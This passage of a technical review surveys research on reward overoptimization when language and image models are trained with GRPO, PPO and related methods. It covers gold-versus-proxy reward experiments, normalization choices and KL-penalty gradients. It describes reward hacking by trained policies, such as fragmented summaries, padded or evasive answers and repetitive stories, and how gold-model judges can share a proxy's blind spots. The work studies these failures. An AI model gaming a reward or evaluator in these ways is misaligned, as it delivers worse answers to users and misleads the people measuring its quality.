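The theory also predicts that gold reward will level off and not fall afterwards. Its proof uses a proxy that scores every answer at its expected gold reward given the data, so a policy's proxy reward equals its gold reward on average. Answers unlike any in the comparisons get an average score, so training doesn't push the policy towards them. A real proxy can overrate unfamiliar answers, and gold reward can then fall.

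### Dr. GRPO on a learned proxy

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) applied the gold-model design to group-based training in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used Dr. GRPO, which omits spread normalization. The policies were Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion. Each proxy started from the same base model as its policy. The gold model for the two smaller policies was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the two larger ones, it was GPT-4.1 Nano, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

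The two tasks were TL;DR, which involves writing a short summary of a Reddit post and has 116,000 training posts, and AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, 10,000 of which were used for training. Each group had eight answers. Pythia policies trained for 2,000 steps and Qwen policies for 500. The Dr. GRPO results in the main comparison average three random seeds. For the two smaller models on TL;DR, each seed had its own starting policy, preference data and proxy, so the variation between seeds reflects the whole pipeline.

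On TL;DR with a KL coefficient of 0.01, gold reward rose until the KL reached about 100 and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. If the plotted KL follows the paper's definition, it is summed over the whole answer. Pythia models could write summaries of at most 53 tokens, so at a KL of 100 such a model would write very differently from the starting model, giving its own tokens, on average, at least 6.6 times the probability that the starting model gives them.

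A KL of 100 is also far more than the formula from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* suggests. With 116,000 comparisons, $\log(1+2pM)$ is at most 12.4, even if every answer is relevant to every prompt. An ideal policy could achieve all of the available gain at that KL, but the Dr. GRPO policy was still improving at eight times that value. This agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses KL inefficiently. A developer who used the formula as a stopping rule would have stopped this run well before its peak.

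The team also investigated why gold reward began to fall. Every 50 steps, they sampled new pairs of answers from the policy and measured how often the proxy and the gold model agreed on which was better. Agreement fell toward chance level (50%) as the KL grew. The smaller Pythia proxy lost accuracy much faster than the larger one, although they started with similar accuracy.

A proxy that ranks answers with 50% accuracy would by itself make gold reward stall. Gold reward can fall if the wrong rankings come with larger score gaps, because Dr. GRPO gives larger gaps more weight. Ono and colleagues built a small artificial example of this. A policy chooses among eight fixed answers, of which three are good, three are bad and two are exploits. The proxy scores the exploits highest, although their true reward is below average. The policy trained with Dr. GRPO ended up choosing the exploits, and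 its true reward collapsed.

The sign of each advantage is a more direct measure of proxy error in group-based training than pairwise accuracy. The sign is wrong if the proxy scores an answer above its group's average while the gold model scores it below, or the reverse. Training then makes a poor answer more likely or a good one less likely. In the Dr. GRPO runs, the share of answers with the wrong sign grew as training went on. Some of these answers may have been scored accurately and got the wrong sign only because an overrated answer raised the group's average.

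One of the overoptimized summaries was for a post by a 17-year-old who had led a girl to believe he wanted to date her and didn't know how to let her down. The trained Pythia model produced a string of fragments separated by slashes, with phrases about possible dates, worries and outcomes, and then repeated some of them. The gold model scored this summary −8.56 and the human summary −0.44.

### Runs that ended better and runs that ended worse

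The team reported how often the gold model preferred a policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer. The table compares this win rate before and after Dr. GRPO training. The ± figures are standard deviations over seeds.

| Task | Policy | Starting model | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% ± 5.4 |
| TL;DR | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% ± 3.1 |
| TL;DR | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% ± 6.5 |
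| TL;DR | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% ± 2.3 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% ± 5.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% ± 4.0 |

Training on a learned proxy improved the larger Qwen model's summaries from mediocre to beating the human summaries nine times out of ten, as scored by the gold model. On general instructions, the same method made both Qwen models worse, though the larger one's drop is not much bigger than the variation between seeds. The experiment doesn't show why the tasks differ. Larger models did better on both tasks, but they were also scored by a different gold model, so the table can't show how much of their advantage is due to size.

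Comparing only the starting and final win rates can also hide overoptimization. Pythia 1B's best win rate during training averaged 55.8%, a gain of 40 points, but it then lost 35 of them and finished 5 points above its starting win rate. The other runs may have had a similar peak that their final win rates don't show.

These results are already somewhat favourable to Dr. GRPO because, for the two smaller policies, the team tried six KL coefficients and kept the one with the best win rate according to the gold model. A developer without a gold model couldn't choose the coefficient this way or know when to stop training at the peak.

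### Group size and the amount of preference data

Ono and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with different group sizes, keeping the total batch the same. The final win rate was 26.2% with groups of 4, 21.0% with groups of 8 and 23.2% with groups of 16. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation of 5.4 points between seeds at a group size of 8, so group size had no detectable effect on the final win rate. The runs didn't use spread normalization, which allows larger advantages in larger groups, so they don't test the effect of that looser limit.

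The amount of preference data mattered much more. The gold model labelled between one and twenty pairs of answers per post, or 116,000 to 2.3 million pairs in total, and the team chose the KL coefficient separately for each amount. Proxy accuracy in the table is the proxy's average agreement with the gold model over the whole run.

| Labelled pairs per post | Pythia 1B, final win rate | Pythia 1B, proxy accuracy | Qwen2.5 1.5B, final win rate | Qwen2.5 1.5B, proxy accuracy |
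|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 52.9% | 66.9% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 58.3% | 94.5% | 66.9% |
| 10 | 55.3% | 57.3% | 94.3% | 68.2% |
| 20 | 64.1% | 59.8% | 95.3% | 69.5% |

Using five pairs per post instead of one raised Pythia's final win rate by 42 points. A law based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ would predict a far smaller gain, but it describes the peak, and the table shows the end of training. With one pair per post, Pythia reached 55.8% before it collapsed. Most of the 42 points therefore come from avoiding the collapse, and the peak may have risen only a little.

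The gains disappear beyond five pairs per post. Ono and colleagues report that the proxy overfits with more than a million pairs and that results get worse. The evidence for this is weak for Dr. GRPO, because Pythia's win rate dropped at ten pairs per post but recovered at twenty. The results for more than one pair per post also seem to come from single runs.

The proxy's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how good the trained policy will be. Training the Qwen proxy on five pairs per post raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point, but raised the policy's win rate by 28 points. Average accuracy counts all pairs equally, while the damage to the policy depends on which answers the proxy gets wrong and how strongly training reinforces them.

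### Image generators with a broken clip

GRPO can also train image generators, and *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports proxy and gold curves for them. The gold score is the average of three learned measures of image quality, scaled so that the model before GRPO training scores 1.00. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow instructions about objects, colours and positions raised the proxy score from 0.63 to 0.94 but lowered the gold score to 0.84. Training it to render text correctly raised the proxy score from 0.58 to 0.94 and lowered the gold score to 0.88.

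The cause of these declines does not carry over to language models. The generators are flow-matching models, which build an image in many small steps with Gaussian noise. For such steps, the probability ratio that GRPO clips averages less than 1. Answers with a positive advantage therefore almost never reach the upper clipping limit, so clipping rarely limits the updates that reinforce them. Correcting the ratio and evening out the gradients across steps raised the gold scores to 0.89 and 0.99 with similar proxy scores.

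Both of those proxies were also automatic checks of the image's content. PickScore was the only proxy in the study learned from human preferences, and training on it raised the gold score from 1.00 to 1.16. The trained model drew nearly the same face whatever the random seed and gave people distorted body proportions, but the usual definition doesn't count this as overoptimization because the gold score rose.

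### What a gold model can't show

The PickScore run illustrates the design's main weakness. The gold model is itself a network trained on preferences and has its own blind spots. When it also labels the proxy's training data, as in the language experiments above, the proxy learns those blind spots too. If the gold model overrates bulleted lists, so will the proxy, and the policy will raise both rewards by writing more lists. The two curves separate only where the proxy departs from the gold model, so any exploit that raises both rewards looks like an improvement. Gold-model experiments therefore probably understate how much quality a policy loses as judged by people.

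Once the policy has drifted far enough, the gold model also has to judge text unlike its own training data. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) discuss this problem at length in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their work adds no curve for group-based training, because they used GRPO to train some of the judges but trained the policies on pairs of answers with online DPO. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from Reddit votes on short stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people had written all of those stories, so this accuracy may not hold for stories from a heavily trained policy.

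Raychev and colleagues' main result may depend on their choice of gold model. They compared judges that give a verdict directly with judges that reason in writing first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the held-out stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the policies trained by the direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating. The gold model also gives its verdicts directly and comes from the same model family, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the direct judges. When another, larger model compared stories from two of the eight settings, it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show that either group of policies was better.

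A gold model that compares answers one prompt at a time also can't detect that a policy has become repetitive. In one run trained on a direct judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the gold rating peaked. Any one of those stories might be good, and a reader would see the repetition only after reading several.

Changing the gold model can change the measured score considerably. Ono and colleagues used three models to grade their Pythia 1B policies after Dr. GRPO training. The win rate was 21.0% with Skywork as the judge, 28.6% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 13.3% with Gemma 3. The ranking of the training methods stayed the same wherever the judges could be compared, so it is more trustworthy than any single percentage. But the comparison did not include the starting model, which had a 15.7% win rate with Skywork, so it doesn't show whether training improved the win rate with the other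 two judges.

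## Experiments with and without the division, and against PPO

In the most direct tests, GRPO does somewhat better without the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. But when researchers measured the damage from a flawed reward, much of it remained after they removed the division. Comparisons with PPO are harder to interpret, because PPO differs from GRPO in many ways besides the scale of its advantages.

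### A chat model trained both ways

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give a statistical argument for dropping the division. They write the score of an answer as

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f_i$ is its true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the scores on a prompt is then about $\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this total to 1 on every prompt, so noise makes up a fraction $\tau^2/(\text{Var}(f)+\tau^2)$ of it. If the answers are nearly equal in quality, that fraction is close to 1.

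The division does harm by changing how much each prompt counts, since it leaves the ratio of quality to noise within a prompt unchanged. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere, while quality has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. Without the division, quality contributes 1.01 to the variance of the advantages, summed over the two prompts, and noise contributes 0.50. With it, quality contributes 0.84 and noise 1.16. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that normalization helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Because they assume random noise, their argument predicts poorer learning more directly than it predicts exploitation of a consistent error.

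They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers per prompt and a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, Athene-RM-8B. GPT-4o judged the results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0. A third benchmark, NoveltyBench, counts how many of a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. They trained with plain GRPO and with two rewards that multiply the reward model's score by a measure of diversity. The first measure is the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. The second is the share of the group's other answers that a classifier judges to differ in meaning from that answer.

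| Reward | Divided by spread? | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 31.9% | 32.6% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Score only | Yes | 48.7% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Score only | No | 52.6% | 61.2% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Score × word diversity | Yes | 48.5% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Score × word diversity | No | 53.8% | 66.5% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
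| Score × meaning diversity | Yes | 51.6% | 62.2% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Score × meaning diversity | No | 55.2% | 65.3% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by 3.5 to 5.3 points with all three rewards. It raised the Arena-Hard score by about 7 points with two of the rewards and lowered it by 0.9 with the third. Each result comes from a single trained model, and the Arena-Hard error ranges for plain GRPO overlap slightly, so the agreement across rewards is stronger evidence than any single difference.

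These results don't show whether the division speeds exploitation, because the comparison gives benchmark scores at the end of training but no proxy reward. The run with the division may have gained proxy reward in ways that lowered quality, or it may have learned less. Both plain GRPO runs finished far above the starting model, so neither had collapsed as Ono and colleagues' smallest model did. The results also show no sign that removing the division reduced the benefit of padding, since the raw AlpacaEval win rate exceeds the length-controlled one by 8.3 points with the division and 8.6 without it.

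Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the division made little difference on mathematics problems scored by an answer checker. This follows from their argument, because the checker's scores contain no noise.

Removing the division while keeping the KL coefficient $\beta$ fixed also changes how strongly the KL penalty acts, which complicates any such test. When the penalty is a separate term in the loss, GRPO weighs $(r_i - \bar r)/s$ against a penalty with coefficient $\beta$. Multiplying both by the standard deviation $s$ gives the same trade-off as an undivided advantage with coefficient $\beta s$. The division therefore makes the penalty weakest relative to the reward on prompts whose scores differ least. A prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 gets an effective coefficient twenty times smaller than one whose scores have a standard deviation of 2.

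### Image generators lose quality either way

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, ran the comparison with no KL penalty, which avoids this complication. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in groups of 24 images on two proxies. One measures whether the image renders text correctly, and the other, GenEval, checks properties such as the number and position of objects. They then scored the images on five measures they had not used in training: three reward models trained on human preferences (PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3), CLIPScore, and an aesthetic score, which rates an image's appearance.

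| Proxy and training | Proxy score | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 text, 0.63 GenEval | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 9.70 |
| Text, with division | 0.93 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 27.9 | 8.11 |
| Text, without division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 22.05 | 0.68 | 28.0 | 8.32 |
| Text, without division, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 5.08 | 22.45 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 9.89 |
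| GenEval, with division | 0.95 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 6.73 |
| GenEval, without division | 0.94 | 4.91 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 28.5 | 6.91 |
| GenEval, without division, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.15 | 22.5 | 0.97 | 28.7 | 10.17 |

The team compared runs at equal numbers of steps, 600 for text and 2,000 for GenEval. Without a KL penalty, the runs with and without the division also reached almost the same proxy score. Slower progress on the proxy therefore can't explain why the runs without the division showed less damage.

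However, removing the division reversed only part of the drop, between 6% and 60%, on the measures that fell during training. HPSv3 fell the most and recovered only 13% of its drop on the text task and 6% on GenEval. Adding a small KL penalty brought all five measures back to at least their starting values, but the proxy score was clearly lower after the same number of steps.

He et al. give the same explanation as Pref-GRPO, that the division magnifies meaningless score gaps between similar images. Their experiment shows that the division can worsen the side effects of a narrow reward, but it doesn't test this explanation on a reward model trained from preferences, because both of their proxies are automatic checks.

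### Scaling over the batch, and leaving one out

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim in *REINFORCE++* that normalizing within each prompt makes a policy overfit, because training rewards it for beating its own other answers to that prompt and not for scoring well overall. They instead normalize over the whole batch. The basic version of their method samples one answer per prompt and uses the batch's mean score as the baseline.

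A Bradley–Terry reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts, so scoring well overall is a questionable target. Part of each answer's advantage over the batch mean reflects which prompt it came from. This adds noise that subtracting the group's mean would remove, though it doesn't change the expected direction of the update.

Hu and colleagues tested REINFORCE++ and GRPO on chat by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, with a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 on Arena-Hard and GRPO scored 46.8. GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward hacking.

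The final scores don't support that interpretation. GRPO moved further from its starting model, but its final answers were no worse, although they were about 3% longer. The two methods also applied different KL penalties. REINFORCE++ subtracted its penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO's standard form puts it in the loss and uses a different estimator. GRPO also sampled four answers per prompt, while REINFORCE++ sampled one.

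REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is a closer comparison for testing the division, because it also uses a group baseline and four answers per prompt but doesn't divide by the spread. It scored 44.6, 2.2 points below GRPO. Li, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on a similar kind of reward. The gaps in both studies are small enough that a different seed or KL setting might reverse them.

The evidence for overfitting comes from an experiment that used an answer checker for rewards. Hu and colleagues trained on just 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested on the 2025 questions. GRPO reached 95% on the training questions but solved 0% of the new ones in a single attempt and 0.4% in 16 attempts. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training questions and solved 2.5% of the new ones in a single attempt and 40% in 16. The gap at 16 attempts suggests that GRPO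 had lost nearly all its ability to find alternative solutions. However, this is ordinary overfitting to a small training set, not overoptimization.

A second version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so it comes closer than the first version to changing only GRPO's divisor. On competition mathematics with Python tools, it averaged 24.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The two group-based methods again used different KL estimators, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

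Hu and colleagues also prove that GRPO's advantage is a biased estimate of how far an answer's score lies from the true average for its prompt. Ono and colleagues likewise cite biased gradients as the reason Dr. GRPO omits the division. The proof assumes independent normal rewards with variance $\sigma^2$. If an answer's score lies $\varepsilon_i$ from the true average, the expected squared spread of its group is

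$$\mathbb{E}[s^2 \mid \varepsilon_i] = \frac{(K-1)^2}{K^2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{K-1}{K^2}\,\varepsilon_i^2$$

An answer with an extreme score therefore increases its own divisor. In a group of four, an answer 2 standard deviations above the average gets an advantage of roughly 1.3, and one 10 standard deviations above gets roughly 1.7. This shrinkage limits the effect of wildly overrated answers on the policy, but it also distorts learning when extreme scores are accurate.

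### Training on random rewards

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested how four algorithms behave when the reward carries no information by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with random rewards. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so the true policy gradient is zero and performance averaged over seeds should stay flat. As expected, RLOO and REBEL, a method that fits changes in the policy's log-probabilities to differences in reward, left performance unchanged with random rewards and improved it with real ones.

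Training on random rewards changed the model considerably under both PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved accuracy with one seed and reduced it with another. Oertell and colleagues also built a toy problem with two options that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted toward whichever option the starting policy favoured, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not.

Oertell and colleagues attribute these effects to heuristics such as clipping and normalization, without separating the two. A symmetry argument suggests that the division doesn't cause a steady drift. If the rewards are drawn independently of the answers and from the same distribution, all the answers in a group have the same expected normalized advantage. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, that expected value is zero.

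Clipping can produce a drift when the policy takes several updates on the same answers. With a margin of 0.2, an option with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1 before clipping stops the increase, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. This would favour options that are already likely, as in the toy problem. It doesn't explain why accuracy rose with some seeds and fell with others, which looks more like accumulated random error.

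Scores from a reward model are partly random when the answers in a group are almost equally good, so some of what a policy learns from them may be unrelated to any exploitable flaw in the reward model. The study is also a reason to distrust comparisons between single runs. If GRPO can raise or lower a benchmark score when trained on random rewards, a gap of a few points between two GRPO runs is weak evidence about the division's effect. How much random rewards change scores may depend on the model, since earlier reports of gains from them came from particular base models, including Qwen's.

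### The same reward under PPO, A2C and GRPO

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several algorithms on learned reward models. Each reward model started from the same base model as its policy and picked the preferred answer in about 70% of held-out comparisons. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, and the policy's win rate serves as the gold reward. The KL coefficient was 0.005, an eighth of the value in DeepSeekMath.

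With raw scores, PPO failed badly on two of the models. When Llama3.1-8B was trained on the HH-RLHF dialogues, the proxy reward rose between about steps 1,600 and 2,500 while the win rate fell. Training then collapsed between steps 2,500 and 4,000. After one epoch on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, Gemma2-2B had a win rate of 0.37% against its starting model on AlpacaEval, and its answers had more than doubled in length.

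PPO also produced some recognizable exploits. When a user asked for help with slides on chip design in aerospace, the policy strung together phrases about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". When another user wanted to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, the policy described beaches, snorkelling and spas at length but gave no prices.

Fu and colleagues also ran GRPO and advantage actor–critic (A2C). Their GRPO runs used five answers per prompt and included the division by the group's spread. A2C is an older method that has a critic, like PPO, but no clipping. The table summarizes the runs on HH-RLHF with raw scores.

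| Base model | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Proxy rises from 4.5 to 5.5 over steps 15,000–17,000 as win rate falls, then both collapse; win rate ends at 40% | Stable, with a mild late divergence |
| Gemma2-9B | Proxy reaches 3.1 by step 3,000 with no gain in win rate, which then falls from about 50% to 0 over steps 3,400–3,800 | Mild divergence over steps 3,400–4,200 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Stable | Proxy rises over steps 1,700–4,200 as win rate falls from 68% to 52% |
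| Qwen3-4B-Base | Stable, little improvement | Win rate rises to about 84% |

GRPO never collapsed, but on Llama3.1-8B it overoptimized for about 2,500 steps. The policy's win rate against its starting model fell almost to 50%, which erased nearly all of its earlier gain. Passing the scores through a sigmoid reduced this loss, and that run ended at about 62%. The Llama run contradicts Fu and colleagues' argument that GRPO avoids reward hacking because it normalizes advantages.

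### Unequal settings

These runs are hard to compare because their learning rates differ. On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO's learning rate was ten times PPO's and twenty times A2C's. GRPO's long decline there may be partly because it moved away from the starting model faster, and A2C may have stayed stable because it barely moved. On Qwen3-4B-Base, where A2C improved little, GRPO's learning rate was forty times A2C's.

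The runs also had different lengths. On Gemma2-2B, A2C trained for half an epoch, or about 21,000 steps, and began to fail around step 15,000. GRPO trained for a fifth of an epoch, or about 8,600 steps if it took the same number of steps per epoch. It stopped well before that point, although its learning rate was nearly seven times higher than A2C's.

The fairest comparison is on Gemma2-9B. Both algorithms trained for a tenth of an epoch, and GRPO's learning rate was twice A2C's, yet A2C's win rate dropped to zero while GRPO's declined only mildly. This is reasonable evidence that GRPO is more stable than an unclipped actor–critic method. It is little evidence about the effect of the division, because GRPO also differed from A2C in having no critic, using clipping and averaging each update over five answers.

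Plotting win rate against proxy reward, with the same reward model and starting policy for every algorithm, would be more informative than comparing runs by training step, as Fu and colleagues do. When an algorithm raises the proxy reward quickly, the policy's quality may peak and then decline in fewer steps, so even identical learning rates and step counts wouldn't show which algorithm exploits a reward model faster. KL isn't a reliable common scale either, as Gao and colleagues showed by comparing PPO with best-of-n.

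### Whether PPO's critic is to blame

Fu and colleagues hypothesize that an unstable critic causes much of PPO's failure. A critic learns by minimizing the squared error of its predictions. When rewards become large, the totals it predicts vary more, and its errors grow. These errors enter the advantages, and the policy takes large steps in poor directions. GRPO has no critic, so it can't fail this way.

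Some of the evidence fits. The critic's loss was smoother when Fu and colleagues bounded the reward, and collapses occurred with PPO and A2C, which have critics, but not with GRPO. Fu and colleagues also give a theorem that bounding the reward at each token limits the variance of the total reward to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. But they trained PPO with $\gamma = 1$, which makes this limit infinite. The intuition still holds, because a single final score between 0 and 1 can't vary much.

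The hypothesis explains the collapses better than the overoptimization before them. In the Llama run with PPO, the proxy reward rose for about 900 steps while the judge increasingly preferred the starting model's answers. A faulty critic could make training erratic, but it doesn't explain why the reward model's scores diverged from the judge's preferences. GRPO showed the same kind of divergence on Llama without a critic. A2C, which has a critic, stayed stable on Llama, so a critic doesn't guarantee a collapse even on raw scores.

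Another of Fu and colleagues' PPO runs suggests that large rewards are not the main cause. They subtracted a running mean from each score and divided by a running standard deviation, which keeps the typical reward's magnitude near 1. PPO on Gemma2-2B still ended with a win rate of 0.12%. Their PPO code also normalizes advantages within each batch, so larger rewards don't automatically lead to larger updates.

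The critic may therefore explain why PPO's training broke down completely while GRPO's only got worse. Replacing PPO's critic with a group mean and changing nothing else would test this more directly. Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs also differed from the PPO runs in the number of answers per prompt and, on most of the models, the learning rate.

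## Where the KL penalty enters and what gradient it gives

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Both multiply an estimate of the same divergence by $\beta$, but they produce different gradients. GRPO's penalty does little to hold the policy back when it starts to favour a phrase the reference policy rarely used, and it is weaker on prompts where the scores are close together.

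### The two placements

Write $\delta_t$ for the log-ratio of the token at position $t$:

$$\delta_t = \log\pi_\theta(o_t) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t)$$

Both probabilities take the prompt and the earlier tokens as given. The log-ratio is positive if the policy now makes that token likelier than the reference does. For an answer of $T$ tokens with score $r$, PPO gives each token the reward

$$r_t = -\beta\,\delta_t \quad (t<T), \qquad r_T = r - \beta\,\delta_T$$

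Training treats these rewards as fixed numbers. The penalty works only by changing which tokens get reinforced.

GRPO leaves the score alone. Ignoring clipping, each token contributes

$$\rho_t\,\hat A_i - \beta\,\hat D_t$$

where $\hat D_t$ is an estimate of the KL divergence at that position. Here training differentiates the estimate itself.

A developer can also put the penalty in the reward under GRPO. Because GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole answer, the code subtracts the scaled sum of the log-ratios, $\beta\sum_t\delta_t$, from the answer's score before computing the group's mean and standard deviation.

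### A correct average can have a wrong gradient

Computing the KL divergence over all possible answers is infeasible, so training estimates it from the sampled tokens. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, trace the three common formulas to a 2020 blog post by John Schulman:

$$k_1 = \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12\delta^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\delta} - 1 + \delta$$

The average of $k_1$ over the policy's own tokens is the KL divergence by definition, although individual values can be negative. $k_3$ adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$ to $k_1$, and this term averages to zero because $\sum \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = 1$. So $k_3$ has the same average as $k_1$, but it is never negative and usually varies less. The average of $k_2$ is not the KL divergence in general.

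Training needs the gradient of that average, and the policy affects the average in two ways. It changes the value of the estimate on each token, and it changes how often each token comes up. For any estimate $k$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$$

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) explains that putting the KL penalty in the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling step. Putting it in the reward gives only the second term. Each placement is therefore correct only if the term it omits is zero.

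The true gradient at one position is

$$\nabla\sum\pi_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \sum\nabla\pi_\theta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \sum\nabla\pi_\theta = \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$$

where the second sum vanishes because probabilities always add up to 1. The true penalty thus weights each sampled token's log-probability gradient by $\delta$. A positive weight lowers the token's probability, and a negative weight raises it. The estimators give these weights:

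| Estimator | Average equals the KL? | Weight when placed in the loss | Weight when placed in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Yes | $1$, which averages to no push at all | $\delta$, correct |
| $k_2$ | No | $\delta$, correct | $\tfrac12\delta^2$ |
| $k_3$ | Yes | $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1 + \delta$ |

Putting $k_1$ in the reward, as PPO does, gives the correct gradient for the KL penalty. So does putting $k_2$ in the loss, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the KL. GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, which gives the wrong gradient even though $k_3$ is an unbiased estimate. The worst mistake is to put $k_1$ in the loss, because its gradient averages to zero while the training log still shows a plausible KL penalty.

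### Tokens that become much likelier

The weights for $k_3$ are close to the true ones when the policy is near the reference, since $1-e^{-\delta}\approx\delta$ for small $\delta$. Further away they separate:

| Token's probability compared with the reference | True weight | $k_3$ in the loss | $k_3$ in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 4.6 | 0.99 | 3.6 |
| 10 times higher | 2.3 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
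| 2 times higher | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 times lower | −0.69 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| 10 times lower | −2.3 | −9.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | −99 | 94 |

An exploit is text that training has made much more likely, such as a stock heading or a flattering opening. The true KL penalty pushes such a token's probability down with a weight that keeps growing with its log-ratio. With $k_3$ in the loss, the weight stays below 1, so a token that is 1,000 times more likely is pushed down almost as hard as one that is 10 times more likely. DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04 scales this weight to less than 0.04, while a lone exploit in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.47.

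However, a token can only gain probability if others lose it, and $k_3$ has a large gradient on tokens that have lost a large share of their probability. Suppose an exploit token rises from 0.1% under the reference to 10% under the policy. When the changes in all the other tokens are included, the true penalty pushes the exploit token's logit (the model's raw score for the token) down about 4.3 times as hard as $k_3$ does. If the token instead rises from 1% to 99%, $k_3$ pushes back about eleven times as hard as the true penalty, but 99% of that push comes from the one sample in a hundred in which the policy picks another token. So $k_3$ resists an exploit weakly while it is spreading, and mostly through rare, large updates once it dominates.

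When $k_3$ is in the loss, its average gradient at each position is that of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which swaps the arguments of the usual $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Shah and colleagues call this the forward KL, but Vojnovic and Yun call it the reverse KL. It mostly penalizes the policy for lowering the probability of tokens that are likely under the reference, and much less for raising the probability of tokens that are unlikely under it.

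The last column of the table shows a different failure. With $k_3$ in the reward, a token that the policy has made 100 times rarer receives a penalty of 94, which makes it rarer still, whereas the true KL penalty would raise its probability back toward the reference model's.

### The cost of what comes later

All these weights concern a single position, but an early token also determines which tokens can follow. Yao and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL over a whole answer weights token $t$ by

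$$\sum_{j\ge t}\delta_j$$

its own log-ratio plus those of every later token. GRPO's loss term differentiates each position separately and leaves out the later ones. This happens even with perfectly fresh samples and even with $k_2$.

Suppose the policy opens an answer with a heading that leads to 50 tokens of padding, each three times as likely under the policy as under the reference. The log-ratios of the padding tokens add up to about 55. At a coefficient of 0.04, the full penalty on the heading is about 2.2, which nearly cancels an advantage of 2.47 if a plainer opening would have led to text with log-ratios near zero. The $k_3$ loss term omits the later log-ratios and penalizes the heading by less than 0.04. For exploits that run through a long answer, this omission can matter more than the choice between $k_2$ and $k_3$.

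PPO includes these later costs because its advantages count all the reward still to come. Yao and colleagues bring them into GRPO by adding the sum after the advantages are ready:

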